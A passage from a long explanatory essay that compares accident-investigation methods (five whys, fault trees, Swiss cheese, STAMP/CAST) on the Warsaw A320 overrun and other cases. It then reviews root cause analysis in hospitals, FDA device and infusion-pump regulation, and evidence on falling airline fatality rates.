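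1. Why did the plane run off the runway? It began to brake with only 1,275 metres left.
2. Why so late? The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until both main legs took weight.
3. Why did the left leg take no weight for nine seconds? The plane was too fast and leaning to the right.
4. Why was it too fast? The pilots had added speed because of the windshear, and the wind was now behind them.
5. Why did they land with that tailwind? They did not act on the wind shown on their display.

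This chain ends with the pilots. But after the second answer, an investigator could have asked why the reversers needed weight on both legs. The designers wanted to stop anyone using them in the air and took weight on both legs as proof of landing, without allowing for a fast landing on one leg. Every step in this second chain is as true as those in the first, but the chain ends with Airbus instead of the pilots.

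The method is quick and gets investigators past the first answer, but it follows one branch of causes, drops the others, and has no rule for choosing which to follow. An airline's investigator may well trace the accident to the manufacturer, while the manufacturer's investigator may trace it to the pilots. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), a critique written for software engineers, recommends asking "how" instead of "why". A question such as "How did the plane come to be so fast?" encourages investigators to describe the wind, the manual and the display together.

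### Fault trees

A fault tree keeps all the branches. The analyst writes the harmful event at the top and works down through everything that could produce it, joining the causes with gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens, while an OR gate needs just one of the things below it. For the spoilers at Warsaw, the tree is short:

- The spoilers stay down (AND)
  - A main leg is not carrying enough weight (OR)
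    - the left leg
    - the right leg
  - The main wheels on one side are turning too slowly (OR)
    - the left side
    - the right side

The AND gate at the top makes the failure look unlikely, because the spoilers stay down only if both the weight and the wheel speed are too low. Suppose, using invented figures, that too little weight on a leg and too low a wheel speed each happen in one landing in 1,000. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of landings, or one in a million.

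Now suppose that one landing in 10,000 is very fast and on a flooded runway, and that these conditions always cause both problems. The spoilers will then stay down at least once in 10,000 landings, 100 times as often as the multiplication gave. Something like this happened at Warsaw. The high speed kept weight off the legs, and Leyman points out that lightly loaded, worn tyres on a flooded runway are ideal for aquaplaning, in which a tyre slides on a film of water.

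A shared cause can also defeat a backup computer. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its main and backup guidance computers both shut down, as designed, in response to the same unexpected value. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, notes that engineers developed fault trees for hardware that wears out at random, and finds them weak against design errors, the only kind software has. John Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, similarly criticizes fault trees for overlooking flawed requirements and bad interactions between components.

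An analyst looking for broken parts would have found nothing to put in the fault tree for the Warsaw accident. The tree could have been drawn easily once someone thought of a fast landing on a wet runway with one leg of the landing gear touching down first, but it was hard to think of that combination.

### Layers with holes

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that move and change shape over time, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the model.

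The defences at Warsaw had many holes. The tower's wind readings were out of date. The manual allowed 20 extra knots and warned that too much speed at touchdown could lengthen the landing roll by about 25 percent, but pilots could not work out the actual distance from its landing tables. The captain in charge was testing a colleague who had not flown for 90 days, and gave him too much freedom to run the landing. An embankment with a radio aerial on top stood 90 metres past the end of the runway, and the published airport guide did not mention it. The last defence, evacuation, mostly worked, and 63 of the 64 passengers got out of the burning plane, largely by helping one another.

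This list is much better than the one the five whys produced, and most of the causes on it lie outside the cockpit. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the official report with their own formal method and concluded that it described some fundamental causes but left them out of its conclusions. For instance, the embankment is among the report's findings but not in its statement of causes.

The Swiss cheese model shows defences as separate slices, which hides how the defences at Warsaw worked against each other. The pilots carried extra speed in case of windshear and banked into the crosswind to avoid drifting sideways, and a lock prevented the reversers from being used in flight. Each precaution made sense by itself, but the extra speed and the banking kept weight off the left landing gear, and the lock kept the reversers from slowing the aircraft until that gear carried weight.

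### Control and feedback

Leveson built her method around interactions of this kind. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, decides what to do based on its picture of the current situation, which it updates from feedback. Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents can happen when this picture is wrong, even if every component works.

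CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the model to an accident that has already happened. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out what the analyst records for each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its picture of the situation, and the context that explains them. Part of such an analysis for Warsaw might look like this:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Picture of the situation | Why |
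|---|---|---|---|
| Braking software | Kept the spoilers and reversers locked | The plane is in the air | It had only weight and wheel speed to go by |
| Pilots | Tried to brake instead of taking off again | Both main legs are on the ground | The bounce on the right wheels felt like a full touchdown |
| Tower | Gave the crew an old wind reading | The wind is light | Data from the weather office arrived late |
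| Lufthansa | Allowed 20 extra knots, although Airbus's manual allowed 15 | Not known | Not known |
| Airbus | Gave pilots no override | Not known | Not known |

For the same nine seconds, the software's model of the situation was the opposite of the pilots' understanding, and neither the software nor the pilots received feedback that would have corrected the error. This method shows that more clearly than the others do. The unknowns are also useful, because investigators could have asked Lufthansa and Airbus about them.

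CAST's main weakness when someone applies it years later is that it depends on knowing people's reasons for their decisions. Leveson used it on a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, and could only guess at some of the managers' reasons because the original investigators had not asked. CAST also does not weight causes by importance, so a late weather report gets the same space as the braking logic. There is little independent evidence that STAMP, the accident model behind CAST, works better than older approaches. Leveson says that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA, the companion method for predicting accidents, and that most of the published ones are weak.

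A finding about feedback has the clear advantage that it can apply to other aircraft. In December 2012 a Russian Tupolev Tu-204 landed fast in a crosswind at Moscow's Vnukovo airport, and only its left main landing-gear leg compressed. The thrust reversers did not deploy, so when the pilots called for full reverse thrust, the engines pushed the plane forward. Five of the eight crew members died. The investigators blamed badly adjusted sensors on the legs and the pilots' departures from procedure, according to Business & Commercial Aviation's *MIT Aims To STAMP Out Accidents* (2019). Tupolev's designers could have used the lesson from Warsaw that a plane can land without compressing both legs, whereas a verdict of pilot error there would have meant little to them.

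### Is there a root cause?

Many organisations want an investigation to identify a root cause, the underlying cause they should remove. *Human factors in accident investigations*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls finding the root causes the key to preventing similar accidents. *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis* (Embrey and Henderson, 2004) found that only a small proportion of British companies looked for underlying causes systematically. It argues that companies that do so can spot trends across many accidents and spend their safety budgets accordingly. Naming just one cause also makes someone responsible for fixing it, whereas a list of 20 factors may leave everyone waiting for someone else to act.

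Critics reply that choosing one cause is arbitrary. Leveson argues that the search tends to stop wherever it is convenient. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, denies that root causes exist, because accidents come from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient".

Leyman built a model of the Warsaw landing and calculated where the plane would have stopped if one thing had been different. The runway was 2,800 metres long.

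| Change | Stopping point (metres from start of runway) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 |
| No long float above the runway before touchdown | 3,035 |
| Tailwind of 10 knots, the limit | 2,955 |
| Normal grip for a wet runway | 2,910 |
| No delay to the spoilers and brakes | 2,745 |
| 20 knots of extra airspeed instead of 29 | 2,700 |

Either of the last two changes would have kept the plane on the runway, so both the braking delay and the excess speed pass the "but for" test. The margins are small, and Leyman, who previously had connections with Airbus, estimated some of the inputs from experience. He also thought that with better grip the wheels would have spun up and unlocked the spoilers, and the plane would have stopped at about 2,350 metres. He concluded that it was "not profitable to try to isolate a single item".

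The figures support the critics on the main point, since there is no good reason to single out either the speed or the braking logic as the root cause. But Dekker's formula oversimplifies, because the long float was not necessary for the accident. The plane would have overrun the runway anyway, and the float only made the overrun worse.

The changes made after the accident also suggest that finding one cause would not have been enough. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa advised its pilots to use less flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus changed the software to reduce lift as soon as the plane touched down. If the investigation had stopped at pilot error, Airbus would have had no reason to change the software.

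Investigators are especially likely to stop at human error because they know the outcome. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight Bias*, from Behind Human Error, reports that the share of incidents attributed to human error in large, complex systems is typically over 70 percent. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy, describes how investigators define a standard after the event and then conclude that people must have fallen short of it because an accident happened.

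The Polish commission held that the crew should have abandoned the landing while this was "still feasible". That criticism is partly hindsight, because the commission had second-by-second data, whereas the pilots had only a few seconds and the touchdown felt normal. Criticizing their approach does not require hindsight, since their display showed the excessive tailwind before they landed and they had talked about the changing wind.

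### Are some accidents unavoidable?

All these methods assume that finding the causes of an accident helps to prevent the next one. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that it always can. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that the people running it cannot follow, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next with little slack in between.

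A presentation from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, gives an example of such complexity. In a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software instead fired a missile in a better position, which was live. Nobody involved knew that the software could do this.

Perrow argues that good management cannot always prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, but tight coupling requires central control, and he argues that no organisation can have both. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods without a major accident, reply that some do have both. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary of this research, such organisations let people on the spot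 make decisions, but use constant training and a strong shared culture to make sure that everyone has the same priorities. They also build in redundancy and put safety first when they plan.

Later researchers tried to reconcile the two sides by looking at how organisations change over time. A good safety record makes people complacent, and daily practice drifts away from written procedure. An organisation can be highly reliable for years and then have the kind of accident Perrow described, when an emergency requires close coordination that its people no longer practise. These researchers also objected to Perrow that the inevitability of an accident hardly matters for a plant that will run for 40 years if the accident would take 10,000 years on average to happen.

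That objection seems right, and it makes Perrow's claim hard to test, because he could always say that a safe system has not run long enough. His warning about complexity is more useful than his prediction. Either a slower approach or different braking logic would probably have prevented the Warsaw accident. But extra protective logic adds complexity, and Leveson notes that redundancy has itself caused accidents.

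### The dispute over the Optus review

In the 2025 Optus outage, hundreds of emergency calls failed after a botched firewall upgrade. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage, listed ten mistakes by engineers at Optus and Nokia and said the mistakes could "only be explained by a lack of care" and a lack of discipline in following procedure.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, responded in December 2025 that he would use the review to teach students what not to do. Several of the ten mistakes were failures to notice something, such as a rising rate of failed calls. He wrote that it is easy to point at a graph afterwards, but that preventing a recurrence requires knowing why the people checking it saw nothing wrong. Another mistake was carrying out the wrong procedure, but that was the approved procedure, and the engineers followed it correctly. The review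 called it "astounding" that staff had attributed alerts to the planned work. Hochstein replied that alerts are often ambiguous, and that the review had not examined whether these were.

There is a reasonable case for Schott's approach. Optus's board asked for the review after people had died, and the public wanted to know who had done what. Specific mistakes point to specific repairs, such as monitoring emergency calls state by state. The review also looked beyond the engineers, finding that Optus had lost effective control of work it had outsourced (ChannelNews, *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*) and that the company's culture had affected its decisions and response times (Michael West Media, *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*, 2025). Hochstein himself praised the review's sections on the contract with Nokia and on incident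 management.

He also overstated his case when he wrote that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process. Some engineers had skipped the meetings meant to assess the upgrade's impact. But he was right about the most important gap, which was the lack of an explanation for why Nokia chose the outdated 2022 procedure that started the outage. The review said only that Nokia chose it "for reasons that are unclear". Without those reasons, Optus can't know whether the next engineer will make the same choice.

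The causes of Optus's fatal Triple Zero outage may now be harder to find. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reported that Optus's chairman promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases" on the day the company published the review. Engineers who expect to be punished have good reason to say little, a problem that a just culture is meant to solve.

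### Blaming the software and stopping there

Investigators can stop too early when they blame software, just as they can when they blame a person. Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents from 1996 to 1999, none of them fatal, and found that several of the official reports blamed the software without examining in depth how it was developed. She sometimes had to learn about the development problems from other sources.

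The board that investigated the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter said the "root" cause was a file of thruster data in English instead of metric units. That explains the loss, but not why nobody caught the error in nine months of flight. The navigation team saw odd results from the file within a week of starting to use it, but kept relying on it without extra checks. Leveson attributed this to complacency after the laboratory's 30 years of successful navigation between planets. A habit of following up odd results would catch more kinds of error than a rule about units would prevent.

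The probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss was almost the reverse of the cause at Warsaw. The sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software apparently registered this as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors gave this false signal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

Leveson recommended that accident boards include more software experts and ask how each error got in and why nobody caught it. The same advice would have helped the Polish commission. Its report describes in detail the conditions for deploying the A320's spoilers and reversers, but does not explain how Airbus chose them or whether anyone there had considered a landing on one leg.

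## How medicine turns incidents into corrective action

Most hospitals investigate serious incidents with root cause analysis, a method they adopted from industry in the 1990s. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced the method to healthcare in 1996, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*. A year later the commission began requiring an analysis after every "sentinel event", an unexpected event that kills or seriously harms a patient.

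The practice spread after November 1999, when the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. It also called for mandatory reporting of deaths and serious harm, and voluntary reporting of lesser errors. Most states now require a root cause analysis after a sentinel event.

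*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State analyzed the root causes of incidents. A team of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved, met once or twice and interviewed the staff concerned. The team agreed on a report within 30 to 60 days and sent it to the hospital's board and the state. American Nurse reports that each analysis takes 20 to 90 hours of staff time.

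### Strong and weak actions

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people behaving differently. The best action removes the hazard from the design, the next best puts a physical guard around it, and the least effective warns people about it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, turned this idea into a three-level scale.

The table applies the scale to an invented case in which a nurse connects a feeding tube to a patient's vein. The last column has real recommendations from *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025), a study of Australian investigations.

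| Strength | Action after the feeding-tube error | Real recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Buy feeding tubes with a connector that does not fit a vein line | Change the electronic record so that only doctors above a certain grade can alter the criteria for an emergency call |
| Medium | Introduce a standard checklist for connecting tubes | Review the ward's short safety meetings to make sure they have a clear structure |
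| Weak | Remind or retrain the nurses | Share the lessons with the relevant department |

The interlocks that AECL eventually fitted to the Therac-25 were strong actions because they worked however fast the operator typed. But ranking actions as strong or weak is a prediction of how well they will work, and researchers who rate a recommendation as weak have usually not measured what happened after the hospital adopted it. The prediction is plausible because staff forget training and change jobs, while a connector designed not to fit the wrong port keeps preventing that mistake.

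### What hospitals choose

Kellogg and colleagues read all 302 root cause analyses that the New York hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any solution. Training made up 20 percent of the solutions, changes to a process 19.6 percent, and reinforcing an existing policy 15.2 percent. (The paper gives the total number of solutions as both 731 and 499, but only 499 fits its average of 4.7 per analysis.)

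In one case a surgical team had left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings. That is a weak remedy, because the policy had just failed. Surgeons went on leaving objects in patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case. The analyses may still have prevented some cases.

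Other researchers have used the three-level scale to rate recommendations. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covers recommendations from public hospitals in Hong Kong, and *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) covers those from the national body that investigates patient safety in England.

| Study | What the researchers rated | Strong | Medium | Weak |
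|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 analyses in Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 investigations in Australia, 2022–2023 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 39 national recommendations in England, 2021–2022 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because each team judged for itself which actions counted as medium. All three teams found very few strong actions.

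One explanation is that investigators still look mainly at people. In 32 of the 300 Australian reports, all the contributing factors concerned the people involved, even though investigators said in almost every report that they took a systems approach. The reports listed about three contributing factors on average. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with recent research in which human factors specialists typically identified 15 or 16 per aviation incident.

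Money and authority also matter, because a ward team can arrange a training session but can't redesign a drug pump. The English investigators knew the hierarchy well and worked at national level, yet they made no strong recommendations. Some told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened recommendations because the organisations receiving them called the original versions unachievable. One recipient said that investigators had not shown "the business case", and another said "we're drowning in it", referring to recommendations from many different bodies.

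Peerally and colleagues considered the argument that the national body should set policy and leave stronger measures to individual hospitals, but their interviews gave them little confidence that hospitals take those measures. The persistent problems with English hospital record systems are another reason to doubt it.

Hospitals also seldom find out whether their actions worked. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 articles on hospital investigations and found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one article, local managers judged that 84 percent of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better and that none had made them worse. These ratings are less reliable because the managers were assessing their own improvements.

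### England drops root cause analysis

England set up a voluntary national system for reporting incidents in 2003. From 2010, its Serious Incident Framework required NHS trusts to investigate every incident that met its definition of a serious incident, which runs to almost two pages, according to *Closing investigations*. Trusts usually used root cause analysis. Couto and Welch (2026) write in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* that by the late 2010s the general view was that the framework did little to encourage learning.

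The NHS introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 to replace the Serious Incident Framework, and made it mandatory for trusts from autumn 2023. The new framework has no "serious incident" category and no threshold that triggers an investigation. Within national rules, each trust investigates in more depth the incidents it thinks it can learn most from. Investigators are supposed to look at how tasks, equipment, staffing and organisation interact instead of searching for a root cause.

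*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from one large mental health trust before and after the change of framework. The trust had completed 28 full investigations in a year under the old framework and seven under the new one. The researchers scored the seven newer reports and seven chosen at random from the earlier group. The newer reports involved patients and families more and were better at treating problems as features of the system.

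The new reports did not recommend noticeably stronger solutions. The seven new reports contained about 135 solutions, compared with 57 in the old ones, but most in both groups belonged to the weakest category. Reinforcing a policy or standard made up 16 percent of the old solutions and 19 percent of the new. Two of the old solutions changed the physical environment, one by installing lockers for patients' phones, but none of the new ones did. Fourteen reports from one trust are not enough to judge how the framework is working nationally, but they suggest that a better method of investigation will not produce stronger actions by itself, which would make sense if the obstacles are money and authority.

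### What device makers must do

A manufacturer can make the strong changes that a ward team can't, and the law obliges it to follow up complaints. The industry calls this duty "corrective and preventive action", or CAPA. Corrective action deals with a problem that has already occurred, and preventive action with one that could occur. In the case of the invented painkiller pump whose running total resets at midnight, the process might go like this:

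1. **Complaint.** A nurse reports that a patient received 43 milligrams in a few hours, although the limit was 40 in any 24. The company records the complaint and decides whether it must report it to the FDA.
2. **Investigation.** Engineers reproduce the overdose by running a pump past midnight. They find the reset and check which other models use the same code.
3. **Fix.** They rewrite the program so that it adds up all doses from the previous 24 hours.
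4. **Check.** They test that the new version enforces the limit and does no harm elsewhere. After releasing it, they watch for further complaints of the same kind.

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL changed the turntable switches without knowing whether they had caused it, and so skipped most of the second and fourth steps.

At that time the FDA's quality rules covered how companies manufactured devices but not how they designed them. Congress gave the agency power over design in 1990, after finding that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls. The resulting Quality System Regulation took effect in 1997 and stayed largely unchanged for almost 30 years.

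On February 2, 2026, FDA's Quality Management System Regulation replaced the Quality System Regulation. The new rule takes most of its requirements from ISO 13485, an international standard already used in many other countries. The standard requires manufacturers to find the cause of a problem, act without undue delay, verify that the action does not make the device less safe, and review whether it worked. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) calls the old and new requirements "substantially similar". The agency expects the change to save about $532 million a year, mostly because companies that sell abroad no longer have to satisfy two sets of rules.

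The FDA added its own requirements about complaints. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) requires a manufacturer to keep records of how it investigated any complaint that a device may have failed to meet its specifications. The manufacturer may skip the investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why. Both provisions leave gaps. A pump that follows a dangerous specification still meets it, and whether two complaints are "similar" depends on a cause that the company may not yet know. The rule partly closes the first gap by also requiring detailed records of every complaint serious enough to report to the FDA.

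Companies will notice the new rule most during inspections. FDA inspectors can now read a manufacturer's internal audits, audits of suppliers and management reviews, which they could not do under the old rule, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. This could make auditors more guarded, just as pilots hesitate to report mistakes to the agency that licenses them. The FDA answers that companies already show these documents to other countries' regulators. Greenlight Guru's *FDA inspections under QMSR* adds that inspectors start from the manufacturer's own risk assessments and examine how it controls changes, including those to software.

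### Recalls and the infusion pumps

If devices already in use have a dangerous defect, the manufacturer usually recalls them. The company may correct recalled devices on site, for example by installing new software, instead of having hospitals send them back. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how much harm the device could do. Between 2005 and 2009, manufacturers issued 87 recalls of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate.

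| Class | Likely harm from using the device | Infusion-pump recalls, 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 14 |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 70 |
| III | Unlikely to cause harm | 3 (the remainder) |

Over the same five years, the FDA received about 56,000 incident reports about infusion pumps, according to its *White Paper* (2010). *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps* (Stobbe, 2010) reported that the agency had linked 710 deaths to pump problems, and that Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, thought this was probably too low. Other accounts give a figure of more than 500. All these figures count reported deaths and share the faults of the MAUDE database, so they don't show how many patients would have lived with a better pump. American hospitals and other users had more than two million of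 the pumps in 2006, but nobody knew how many infusions they delivered.

Software defects were among the most common problems. Some pumps did not sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others gave false alarms. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, a fault called "key bounce", so a nurse who entered a rate of 10 could get 100.

Other pumps had confusing screens, some of which did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A 70-kilogram patient weighs 154 pounds, so a nurse who typed 154 into a pump that used kilograms would give 2.2 times the right dose.

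Both faults look like use error. A nurse who sees 100 on the screen will assume she pressed the key twice, and Stobbe reports that doctors and nurses had often blamed their own typing. By 2010, FDA officials believed that software and design were the real source of many of these problems. The agency also concluded that responding to each pump separately had "not been adequate", because the same problems kept appearing in different manufacturers' products. This is a good argument for pooling reports, because someone who reads 56,000 of them can see a pattern even though a hospital with one odd overdose has little reason to suspect the keypad.

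The FDA began by asking manufacturers for much more information before it would clear a new pump for sale. It wanted design details, an explanation of how the company had reduced each risk, and tests where people would use the pump, such as a busy ward or a patient's home. It also offered to have its experts check a company's code for errors. Its final guidance asked for a "safety assurance case", a structured argument that connects each hazard to the features that control it and explains why they are enough.

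The FDA had planned to turn the guidance into a binding regulation, but *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the agency's later account of the programme, lists only guidance, which is not binding. Still, a manufacturer that ignores the guidance may have trouble getting its pump cleared. From November 2011, the FDA also inspected all 20 registered makers of infusion pumps. It reports that inspection findings improved, and that a trial of safety assurance cases with 30 applications led to more clearances without slowing its own reviews.

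These results concern paperwork and factories. The FDA's account gives no figures for recalls, injuries or deaths after 2009, so it does not show that the programme reduced any of them. Serious recalls continued. In 2020 BD recalled its widely used Alaris pumps because of software errors, and the FDA put the recall in Class I. Across all medical devices, software recalls rose over the five years to 2015, according to MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic*.

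A count of recalls would be hard to interpret. Inspectors who visit every factory will probably find defects that would otherwise be missed, so a successful programme could increase recalls for a while. A fall could mean safer pumps or less vigilant companies. The number of patients harmed per million infusions would be a better measure.

### When the repair causes the next failure

Of the 242 software recalls in the FDA's study of 1992 to 1998, 192 came from defects that manufacturers introduced when they later changed the software. This is a strong reason not to treat a software fix as a minor job. The study does not show that most changes are dangerous, because the number of changes that went well is unknown. It also mostly covers the years before June 1997, when the FDA began to require manufacturers to validate their software, which means showing that it does what its users need.

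The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) suggests several reasons why changes to software can cause failures. Parts of a program depend on one another, so a small change in one place can cause problems elsewhere. The people who make the change may not have written the original program and may not know about these dependencies. Because software is quick and easy to change, managers may also think it needs less control than hardware, whereas the FDA thinks it needs more.

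A sensible repair to the painkiller pump can still go wrong. Suppose the old program kept its running total in memory that survived a loss of power. The new one stores a list of recent doses instead, and the programmer puts the list in ordinary memory, which is erased when the pump loses power. Engineers run the pump past midnight, see that it enforces the limit, and release the update. When a nurse later changes the battery, the list disappears and the pump allows the patient another 40 milligrams. The engineers hadn't thought to test a battery change because the update left the startup code unchanged.

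After changing a program, engineers repeat tests on the parts they did not change to check that those parts still work. This is called regression testing. The FDA advises manufacturers to work out how far the effects of a change could spread, and then to test every part it might affect.

Such testing takes time, and the original defect can kill someone in the meantime. AECL was still revising its plan for the Therac-25 when the last patient at Yakima received an overdose, and the Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran a day late. It is often safest to reduce the danger immediately without writing new code. In the A320 case, airlines went back to an earlier software version they had already flown with.

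The maker of the painkiller pump could tell hospitals to set the limit at 20 milligrams instead of 40. The total would still reset at midnight, but a patient could get at most 20 milligrams before midnight and 20 after, so no one would receive more than 40 in 24 hours. Some patients would be in more pain, and the measure would fail whenever a nurse forgot to set the lower limit. On the three-level scale it is a weak action, acceptable for the weeks it takes to test a proper repair. At Palmdale, the FAA relied on a measure of this kind, the 30-day restart, for months.

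## Whether learning from incidents prevents deaths

Airline travel has become far safer over the past 50 years, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from studying accidents and how much from newer planes, partly because accidents influenced the design of the newer planes. The evidence from hospitals is mixed, and software makers have hardly measured whether they repeat their failures.

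### The fall in airline deaths

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. From 2018 to 2022, it was one in 13.7 million, according to research by Arnold Barnett and a co-author at MIT, reported by MIT News. The risk has fallen by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016 (IATA 2026). The rate in 2025 was worse than the recent average, with eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or one in 4.8 million, and 394 people on board died. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June and the collision of a regional jet with a military helicopter near Washington in January accounted for 77 percent of those deaths. A single year is a poor guide to the trend, since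 2023 had only one fatal accident.

If investigations prevent accidents, one might expect regions that complete more of them to have fewer. IATA's figures allow a rough check.

| Region | Accident reports completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
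| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa fits the expectation that regions completing fewer investigation reports have more accidents, but the other seven regions do not. The former Soviet states complete the most reports and have the second-highest accident rate. This is weak evidence that investigations don't prevent accidents, because airlines can learn from reports published in other regions. Africa's rate also has other explanations, such as its heavy use of propeller planes, which worldwide have nearly four times as many accidents per flight as jets.

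### The Safety Team's 83 percent

The best-known claim that organised learning prevents deaths concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the US government and the airline industry set up in 1997 after 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months. It aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. Teams of specialists worked through past crashes step by step, listed measures that might have prevented each one, and scored them for effectiveness and feasibility. They listed 106 measures for crashes into terrain alone. They combined the best measures into a few dozen projects, including terrain warning systems, pilot training and standard procedures.

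FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) states that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation, a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of slides hosted by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explains the calculation. For each accident, analysts take the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. They add up these shares and divide by the number of flights. From 1987 to 2000, the shares from 77 accidents added up to 43.9 over about 118 million flights, a risk of about 1 in 2.7 million per flight. The calculation excludes hijackings and other security events.

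The Safety Team's slides show an 82 percent fall in the fatal accident rate between 1996 and 2007, using five-year averages of actual accidents (Commercial Aviation Safety Team). The 73 percent figure in AeroSafety World (2007), from an article by an FAA analyst who had taken part in the team's work, is an estimate of what its safety projects should have achieved. The team's analysts judged how much each project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, then added up the reductions for the projects in place. The estimate is accurate only if their scores were right, and people who already know how a crash happened may find it easy to believe that their remedy would have stopped it.

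The size of the fall in deaths also depends on which years are compared. Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* records one death on US airlines in 1998 and three in 2008, so comparing only those years would show deaths tripling. Deaths averaged 159 a year over the five years ending in 1998 and 18 a year over the five years ending in 2008, a fall of 89 percent. But the first period includes the run of crashes that led to the Safety Team's creation, and deaths would probably have fallen after such a bad run whatever anyone did. Measured from the 1990 to 1993 average of 31 deaths a year, the fall is only 41 percent.

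A longer comparison suggests that most of the fall was real. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 planeloads over those 23 years, or 0.6 a year. The earlier figure was 43.9 planeloads over 14 years, or 3.1 a year, so the annual loss fell by about 81 percent.

It is unclear how much of this improvement the Safety Team caused. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". In *Safer Skies*, the pilots' union ALPA asked whether the improvement came from the joint safety work or from things such as conferences on corporate culture and fatigue. No similar country bought the same planes without having such a team, so there is nothing to compare the United States with.

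FlightGlobal reported that the team's second goal was to halve the risk again by 2025, to one chance in 225 million flights. At that rate, US airlines would lose one full plane about every 20 years. IATA's figures imply that North American airlines lost the equivalent of two full planes in 2025 alone, which puts the risk over the last five years at about ten times the target. The Washington collision was also a failure to learn from near misses. The NTSB found afterwards that FAA data already included more than 15,000 cases since October 2021 in which a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile of each other near that airport, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation.

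### Newer planes

Aircraft makers give technology much of the credit. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each.

| Generation | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
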